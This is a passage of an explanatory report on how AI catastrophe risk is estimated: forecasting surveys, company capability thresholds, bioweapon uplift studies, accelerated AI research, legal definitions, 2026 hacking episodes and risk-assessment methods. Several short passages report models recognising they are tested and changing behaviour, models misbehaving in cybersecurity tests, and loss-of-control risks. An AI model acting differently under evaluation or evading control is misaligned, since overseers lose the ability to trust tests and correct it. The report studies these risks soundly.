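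These results are hard to reconcile with Kaplan and Garrick's claim that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same probability. The participants shared their arguments for months and had a reason to listen to each other, but still disagreed. If differences in background knowledge explain the disagreement, as they might for the experts of 1957, then a survey's result depends heavily on whom the organisers invite.

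### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, can already be checked against results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, one of the more bullish members of the LEAP panel, predicted in 2025 that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these,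 the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with results at the end of that year. Forecasters expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where they expected 62 percent and the best score was 82 percent. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A catastrophe would also be an effect on the world, and forecasters who underestimate how quickly AI abilities improve may still be roughly right about when the consequences will follow, or even expect them too early.

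If we ignore catastrophes from weaker systems, the probability splits into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe | capability)

Benchmark forecasts test only the first factor, the chance that AI becomes highly capable. Suppose two people both give a 90 percent chance that AI will surpass humans at most tasks by 2035. One puts the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the other puts it at 1 in 3. Their overall estimates are 0.09 percent and 30 percent, but their records on benchmarks could be identical.

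The panel's answers can be used to estimate roughly how much its expectation of slow AI progress might affect its risk estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute says that moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk about five times. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Someone who accepts Todd's findings and now expects rapid progress should therefore raise the panel's overall estimate from 0.3 to 1 percent for 2030, and from 2 to 5 percent for 2050. Even after these large increases, the panel's estimates would be far below Hubinger's. The remaining disagreement is about what such systems would do once they existed.

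### Do the numbers mean anything?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk likewise describes p(doom), the estimated probability of such a catastrophe, as a hunch expressed as a percentage.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of AI extinction rely on judgement because they have neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory. Expressing that judgement as a number makes it look better founded than it is. Car insurers, by contrast, can base a probability on past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood.

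They also argue that a forecaster's good record can't show that their estimate of a rare event is reliable. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell who was better. With the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion.

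Those numbers are so large because so few of the events in the mix are rare. Researchers could instead ask about 300 separate events that each have a true probability of one in a million. The second forecaster would expect three to happen and would almost certainly see none, which by the 3/n rule is enough to reject a probability of 1 percent. A well-chosen test can therefore expose a habit of exaggerating small risks. But it would have to use subjects other than AI extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting events such as elections carries over to that question.

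They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and then work alongside others who agree. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

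A reader's comment under the essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. This objection doesn't apply to their more modest advice to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people keep track of who predicts AI progress well, and that they can complement scenarios and predictions in words. Numbers also reveal disagreements that words hide. In the Malibu dispute, officials could settle on "negligible" because nobody had to say what it meant. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" and the panel's 2 percent are both rough, but they clearly conflict. A government that does nothing about AI is also acting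 on some view of the odds, whether or not it states one.

Survey estimates are probably most useful for comparisons within one group of respondents. Lewis's reviewers trusted the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of accidents but not its estimates of how often they would happen, and the same caution applies to AI surveys. If the Delphi experts exaggerate every risk by a factor of ten, their averages are useless as absolute probabilities, but their view that safeguards would nearly halve the risk from dangerous capabilities could still be right. Even that comparison is uncertain, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the safeguards in a single sentence, and each expert may have imagined a different set.

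### Effects on policy and funding

Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission largely stopped studying molten cores because they believed a meltdown was not credible. Nobody seems to have documented an equally clear case of an AI forecast changing a law or a budget.

Officials do not always draw the expected conclusion from a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put p(doom) at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. Such confusion is unsurprising given the experiments on probability neglect. Alexander thinks politicians are hard to interest in forecasts, but that the rationalists and effective altruists most involved in AI safety take them seriously, so good AI forecasts could quickly influence their grants. His view is an informed impression of what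 might happen and does not measure what forecasts have changed so far.

Funders have paid for the forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a recommended grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the LEAP panel, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the Delphi study. To show that the results influenced other spending, a researcher would need to find decisions that changed after publication and rule out the many other reasons to worry about AI in 2026 as the cause.

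On June 12, 2026, shortly after the panel's survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute does not link the order to any forecast. The panel members who had expected early government restrictions mostly argued from what models could already do, rather than from a probability of catastrophe. They cited Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that a dangerous level of capability had arrived.

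## Capability tests and safety thresholds in AI companies and law

AI companies test models for abilities that a catastrophe would require, because they can't stage a catastrophe to see whether a model would cause one. They use the results to help decide who may use a model and under what restrictions. Some laws now define which catastrophes the companies have to plan for. Anthropic has twice acted on one of its thresholds without establishing that a model had the relevant ability. In 2025 it could not show that the model lacked the ability, and in 2026 it expected future progress to cross the threshold.

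### From a feared attack to a safeguard

Each test begins with a scenario for how a disaster could happen. In the scenario that has most influenced company rules, a person with some scientific training but no experience of weapons uses an AI model to make and release a known pathogen. Analysts identify what help that person would need beyond books and search engines, and test whether the model can provide it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies this capability as the hazard, the release as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence.

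Companies cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so testers choose a proxy, such as harmless laboratory work, exam questions about failed experiments, or a written plan that experts grade. The company then sets the threshold and the safeguards that go with it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar threshold for help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 refers to help that adds expected harm on a severe scale when given to people with low to medium resources. Expected harm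 depends partly on probability, so a capability test alone is not enough to check whether a model meets this definition, taken literally.

Testers also need a baseline for measuring "help". OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Keeping the baseline year fixed lets testers measure cumulative improvement. If they compared each model only with its predecessor, ten improvements of 20 percent would each look minor, although together they would multiply a user's ability about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

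According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold for known weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons. To pass the higher threshold, a model would have to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic held its judgement on novel weapons "with some uncertainty".

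A model past the lower threshold gets several safeguards. Programs called classifiers screen requests and answers, and outside researchers earn rewards for finding ways around them. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards. Organisations doing medical or security research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

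### The "cannot rule out" rule

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for biological weapons, as it had for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

Part of the evidence came from an uplift study in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, or 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true scores could have been as close as 38 and 50 percent or as far apart as 12 and 76, a ratio of anywhere from 1.3 to about six. Those extremes are unlikely, because both averages would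 have to be far off in opposite directions, but a trial this imprecise could hardly settle the question.

What a company does after an ambiguous test result depends on its rule. If the rule requires safeguards only after a test proves the danger, the company releases the model without them, but if it requires them whenever the company "cannot rule out" the danger, the company adds them. Anthropic's choice of the second rule is easy to defend by comparing the harm from each mistake. Unnecessary classifiers annoy some legitimate biologists and lose some sales, while missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic. This reasoning applies Price's principle that a larger possible loss justifies a precaution at a lower probability, without requiring anyone to state the probability.

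Other companies took similar positions. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind uses an early-warning level below its threshold, and reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

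Capability tests can never completely rule out a dangerous capability, so a safety rule that relies on them has a gap. If a model fails a task 60 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 5 percent under the 3/n rule, and a determined user can try more than 60 times. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and that decision is again a judgement of probability.

Another source of doubt is that newer models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internal audit of how Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's published results give little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which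 direction. The audit examined conduct rather than knowledge of biology, but a model that behaves differently when tested could also hide an ability.

A company that always adds safeguards when in doubt will eventually face the same doubt about its next threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model given stronger safeguards did not need even stronger ones. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it wanted. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

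Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version calls for developers to make strong arguments that a model is safe, instead of assigning each model to a fixed safety level. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. That may be true, but the new policy makes a threshold a weaker promise than it was when Opus 4 came out.

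### What uplift studies have found

In the best-known early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at the research institute RAND had 12 teams of three plan a biological attack on paper. Each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams used only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. Expert judges rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and the models are now several generations old.

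The Opus 4 trial also used written plans, but a larger trial took place in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on harmless tasks that model parts of virus research (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

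This result offers only limited reassurance about the models of mid-2025. Because hardly anyone in either group finished, a trial of this size would have missed a doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a result just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

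Tests on a computer showed a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

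The laboratory and computer results are compatible if AI is better at telling a novice what to do than at teaching the manual skill to do it. Neither trial tested whether participants could obtain restricted materials, avoid the police, produce a weapon or release it. The participants were also volunteers with a deadline, whereas an attacker might persist for years or give up after a week. None of the trials can measure how many people would want to attempt an attack.

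A hypothetical attack shows why the missing stages matter. Suppose it has four stages and a novice has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each, which gives 1 in 10,000 overall. A model that triples the chance at the planning stage raises the total to 3 in 10,000, and a test of planning would easily detect the change. A model that raises the chance at every stage by a factor of only 1.4 increases the total slightly more, to about 3.8 in 10,000 (1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8), but a small trial of any one stage would probably miss the improvement. If a novice cannot get through one of the stages even with AI, help with the others makes no difference.

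### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that once models do much of the work of building better models, other dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its earlier rate and the automation of research plausibly explained a substantial part of the increase.

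Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping the researchers. Suppose progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

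rate of progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing power)

If computing power for experiments doesn't increase, tripling the rate requires 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times. The formula is very simple and surveys of this kind are unreliable, so the two figures may be close partly by luck.

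METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, had already questioned Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Part of the case rested on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's size and wording made it too weak to show much about overall risk.

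In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

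METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they compared progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Method | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
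|---|---|
| Main estimate, on an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

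The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so measurement could not establish whether progress had passed the threshold of 2. On November 10, in a filing for its sale of shares quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. These statements are consistent because the company's pace of progress can meet the threshold even if no single model does.

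There is a good reason to take expectations into account, because test scores describe models that already exist and security measures take months to build. A company that waits for proof will be late. Cotra thinks METR's evidence showed that the threshold had already been crossed. The drawback of relying on expectations is that nobody can show at the time that they are wrong, particularly when the evidence is secret. The company also has conflicting incentives. Fast progress attracts investors, who were the filing's main readers, but it may invite regulation, and American law penalises companies that mislead investors.

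Crossing the threshold has modest consequences. If Anthropic redacts important parts of the public version of a risk report on such capable models, it has to get an outside review of the report. It also plans ambitious security projects, which it had begun by April, and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development. It promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

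A model can meet a capability threshold without being dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Catastrophe as the law defines it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,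 or evading its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments aligned the definition with California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act refers to "systemic risk" without specifying a number of deaths. Such a risk must come from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the European market, through the models' reach or through effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others.

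Some invented cases show where the definitions differ:

| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Included | Weapons are a named risk |
| Criminals direct a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage | Probably excluded, because people supervised it | Cyberattacks are a named risk |
| A chatbot contributes to 200 suicides in separate conversations | Excluded, because there is no single incident | Included if developers identify it as systemic |
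| A model helps lenders discriminate against a million people | Excluded | Not a named risk, though fundamental rights count |
| An army's lawful use of a model leads to 80 deaths | Excluded if the army is American | The Act excludes military use |

California's definition also leaves out information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. That makes sense for information already in a library book, but it raises the baseline problem again, because a model can make scattered public information much easier to use.

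Like "credible" for reactors, "foreseeable and material" sets a minimum probability without giving a number. A developer and a regulator can therefore disagree about whether a risk meets that minimum, as officials did over the fault at Malibu.

The 50-death threshold in California's law is far below what companies usually mean by catastrophe. OpenAI's framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles the legal definitions in separate documents. The laws therefore cover some smaller accidents that company policies do not. Both the laws and the policies tend to omit slow harms. Of the six catastrophic risks Chin examines, companies typically test for weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, but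 not for gradual loss of control, environmental damage or geopolitical instability.

### Hacking in 2026

In hacking, unlike biology, there are events to compare with the expectations. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after using OpenAI and Google models to check the code. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation.

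The people who warned about the capability were right, since AI had helped to find serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, but the catastrophe did not follow. Defenders may have used the same ability first and reacted quickly, or capable attackers may have happened not to try. A single episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and Britain's cybersecurity agency agrees. According to the *Financial Times*, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both companies plan to move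 to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027.

This discovery of new cryptographic weaknesses shows a limit of proxy tests. In a typical hacking test, a model has to find a flaw that the testers already know about, so even a perfect score shows only that the model can do what some expert has already done. A company that bases its threshold on such tests could have a model that passes them all and still not know what else the model can find.

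The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove the capability itself. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point gain. Most of the hacking ability apparently came from general programming and reasoning skills, which the company did not want to remove.

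Anthropic's July policy lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, but the company tests and restricts hacking abilities under other procedures. According to the September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

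### The absence of a biological catastrophe

Nobody is known to have used an AI model to cause a biological catastrophe. About 18 months have passed since Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would help with one. By the 3/n rule, 1.5 years without a catastrophe exclude only rates above two a year, and nobody had predicted a rate that high. If the yearly probability were 1.5 percent, the higher figure in the survey of biosecurity specialists, the chance of 18 months without a catastrophe would still be about 98 percent.

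The absence of attacks so far has several possible explanations. Models may not help enough, few people may want to make such weapons, or the safeguards may have stopped those who tried. Sceptics favour the first two explanations and companies the third, but the lack of attacks fits all three equally well. If the safeguards are responsible, removing them because there have been no attacks would be a serious mistake.

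Risk assessors could learn more from smaller events, as reactor analysts might have learned from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. Useful figures would include how many users seriously sought help with weapons, how far they got, and which safeguard stopped them. Companies hold much of this information. California requires them to report critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly covers actual harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, so a weapons request that a classifier blocked would not ordinarily count.

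### Did speculative risks displace established safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI companies have set their own risk limits, based on speculative dangers and a supposed arms race with China, and have replaced evidence about failures with tests of general ability. They contrast this with traditional safety engineering, in which a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate for a specific use, and engineers then have to show that a system stays below that limit. They trace the traditional approach to Chauncey Starr's work on acceptable risk.

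Khlaaf and West contrast company thresholds with safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. At the strictest level, a device may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The claim that "the model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe" contains no such number, and nobody has defined its terms precisely enough to check it. They also point out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can safely help an army choose targets.

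That criticism of general tests is convincing for systems that could kill people by making mistakes, but it applies less well to the biological threshold. A model that gives accurate advice on making a weapon is working as its user intends, so a lower failure rate would make it more dangerous. Khlaaf and West reply that misuse is not new and that existing fields, such as nuclear non-proliferation, already deal with it. But specialists in those fields also have to assess what a technology enables people to do, which is what capability evaluations measure.

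Companies could set numerical targets for their safeguards. By the 3/n rule, a classifier would have to stop 30,000 harmful requests without a miss to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That figure would be less informative for a classifier than for a valve, because attackers change their methods until something works. Once one of them publishes a successful trick, thousands of others can copy it, which makes it the equivalent of a common-cause failure in a reactor.

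The historical part of the argument is weaker. Khlaaf and West describe the nuclear thresholds of the Cold War as products of broad democratic deliberation. But officials withheld the 1965 accident study, and the NRC did not adopt its safety goals until 1986, so there was no settled standard for AI companies to displace. However, a public agency could refuse to license a nuclear plant, and AI developers mostly don't face such an agency.

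It is also doubtful that fear of extinction caused the shift. Khlaaf and West treat existential warnings and arms-race arguments as parts of one movement, but people who fear extinction usually want AI development to slow down, while those who fear losing to China want it to speed up. Their paper quotes an American official's view that the AI future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". This is evidence that enthusiasm for rapid adoption, rather than warnings of catastrophe, weakens standards.

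The critics' strongest point is about who decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement, and in some cases the board and an oversight trust must also approve it. The company partly agrees with the critics. It recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough, and it suggests national regulation as one way to do this.

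### Capability or deployment?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that harm depends less on what a model can do than on how people deploy it. They expect AI, like electricity, to spread only as fast as organisations can adapt, which would leave time to respond. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can prevent misuse, because a model often lacks the context to recognise it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish an honest advertiser from a fraudster. They would rely mostly on defences outside the model, such as email filters, software updates, controls on dangerous materials and preparation for epidemics.

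The PHP episode fits this view well because the outcome depended on how quickly people installed fixes. The laboratory trial also fits well, since capable models did not give novices the skills of virologists. Companies also accept part of the argument in practice. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and they differ in risk only because of their safeguards and who gets access. Anthropic's risk reports now cover safeguards and how harm could occur, as well as capabilities.

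Safety researchers reply that some harms don't need wide deployment. One person with a contagious pathogen would be enough, and vaccines take months to develop at best. OpenAI's framework reflects this concern by focusing on severe harms that would be immediate or irreversible. Automated AI research is a harder case for the "normal technology" view. It only requires a few companies to use models internally, which they already do, so the slow adaptation of hospitals, banks and schools would not delay it.

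Controls on deployment also stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run it without the original safeguards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap persists, restricting access to a new closed model gives defenders about half a year to repair their software before similar abilities are available to everyone. That delay is much more useful for fixing a website than for replacing the world's cryptography or stockpiling a vaccine.

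## Trials of nuclear and insurance methods on AI risk

Capability tests show what a model can do, but not how likely a disaster is or what it would cost. To estimate those, researchers have borrowed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from nuclear power, scenario exercises from terrorism insurance, and compulsory liability cover from American nuclear law. Researchers have developed PRA the furthest. One group has built a prototype for assessing a whole AI system, and another has used real models' test scores to estimate the cost of AI-assisted cybercrime. Scenario exercises and compulsory insurance work in the industries they come from, but for AI catastrophes they are still proposals.

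### PRA for a whole AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a workbook that takes an assessor through a PRA of a general-purpose AI system. A reactor analyst can start from a list of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no parts that fail separately at known rates. The workbook therefore starts from a list of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and connections, and the areas of life it could harm.

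For each aspect, the assessor asks what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same. The assessor also considers harm from a system that works too well, such as by inventing an effective scam, and from one that fails, such as by misjudging conditions at a power plant. A long list of prompts should help with the problem of missing branches seen in the fault-tree experiments, though Wisakanto and colleagues concede that assessors may fixate on the examples they are given.

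The assessor then writes out a pathway from the aspect to the harm, estimates the probability of each step given the steps before it, and multiplies. Here is an invented pathway, covering one year:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The model can find usable flaws in power-grid software | 1 in 2 |
| A criminal group tries to use it against a grid | 1 in 5 |
| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 3 in 10 |
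| The blackout kills at least 700 people | 1 in 100 |

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

The workbook uses a risk level from 0 to 9 rather than using this figure directly. A table gives the risk level for each combination of likelihood and severity. There are nine likelihood bands, most of them a factor of ten wide, and six levels of severity, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The blackout falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and in the third level of severity, so its risk level is 4.

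Some inputs can come from tests. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who get past a safety filter 30 percent of the time, which an assessor could use as partial evidence for the third step. But this is a success rate per attempt, not a probability per year. A group that makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. Using 97 percent instead of 30 percent raises the result to almost 1 in 1,000. The risk level is still 4 because both results fall within the same band.

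No test measures how often criminals would try, or how many people a blackout would kill. If each of the last three probabilities could independently be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 3^√3, or about 7. The result then ranges from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 500, and the risk level from 3 to 5. An assessor could still use this wide range to decide whether this pathway deserves attention before one at level 8.

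The invented hazards A and B from the start of this report, which had equal expected losses, also get equal risk levels here. Each lies on the border between two bands, so each gets a 3 or a 4. If B's yearly probability is really 1 in 1,000, its level rises to 5 or 6. If it is 1 in a billion, the published table has no band for it, because the second-lowest band ends at 1 in 100 million and the lowest begins at 1 in a trillion. An assessor would give B a 3 by rounding up or a 0 by rounding down. For a catastrophe of the highest severity, the choice would be between 6 and 0. The gap looks like an oversight, as does another entry in the tables, where 15,000 long-term unemployed count as more severe than 12 million.

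Another problem, a more deliberate one, is how the workbook combines pathways. A reactor PRA adds up the frequencies of all the accident sequences, while the workbook reports only the highest risk level among its pathways, so that milder results don't dilute a serious one. This can understate the total risk. Ten separate pathways like the blackout would have a combined probability of about 3 in 1,000, which is level 5, but the report card would show a 4. The workbook also keeps the highest estimate when assessors on a team still disagree after discussion, which pushes the result up. The final number is therefore a guide to the worst pathway anyone found, not an estimate of the total risk.

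The paper presents a method and a prototype rather than the results of assessing a real system. It describes the workbook as an alpha version in its first user tests. Specialists who reviewed the workbook liked being able to split complicated scenarios into steps, but asked for exercises to calibrate the assessors first.

### Putting a price on AI-assisted cybercrime

Few researchers have published actual risk estimates for advanced AI, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes, and for some dangers, such as loss of control, there is no history to base them on. Cybercrime has plenty of history. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. In each model,

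yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

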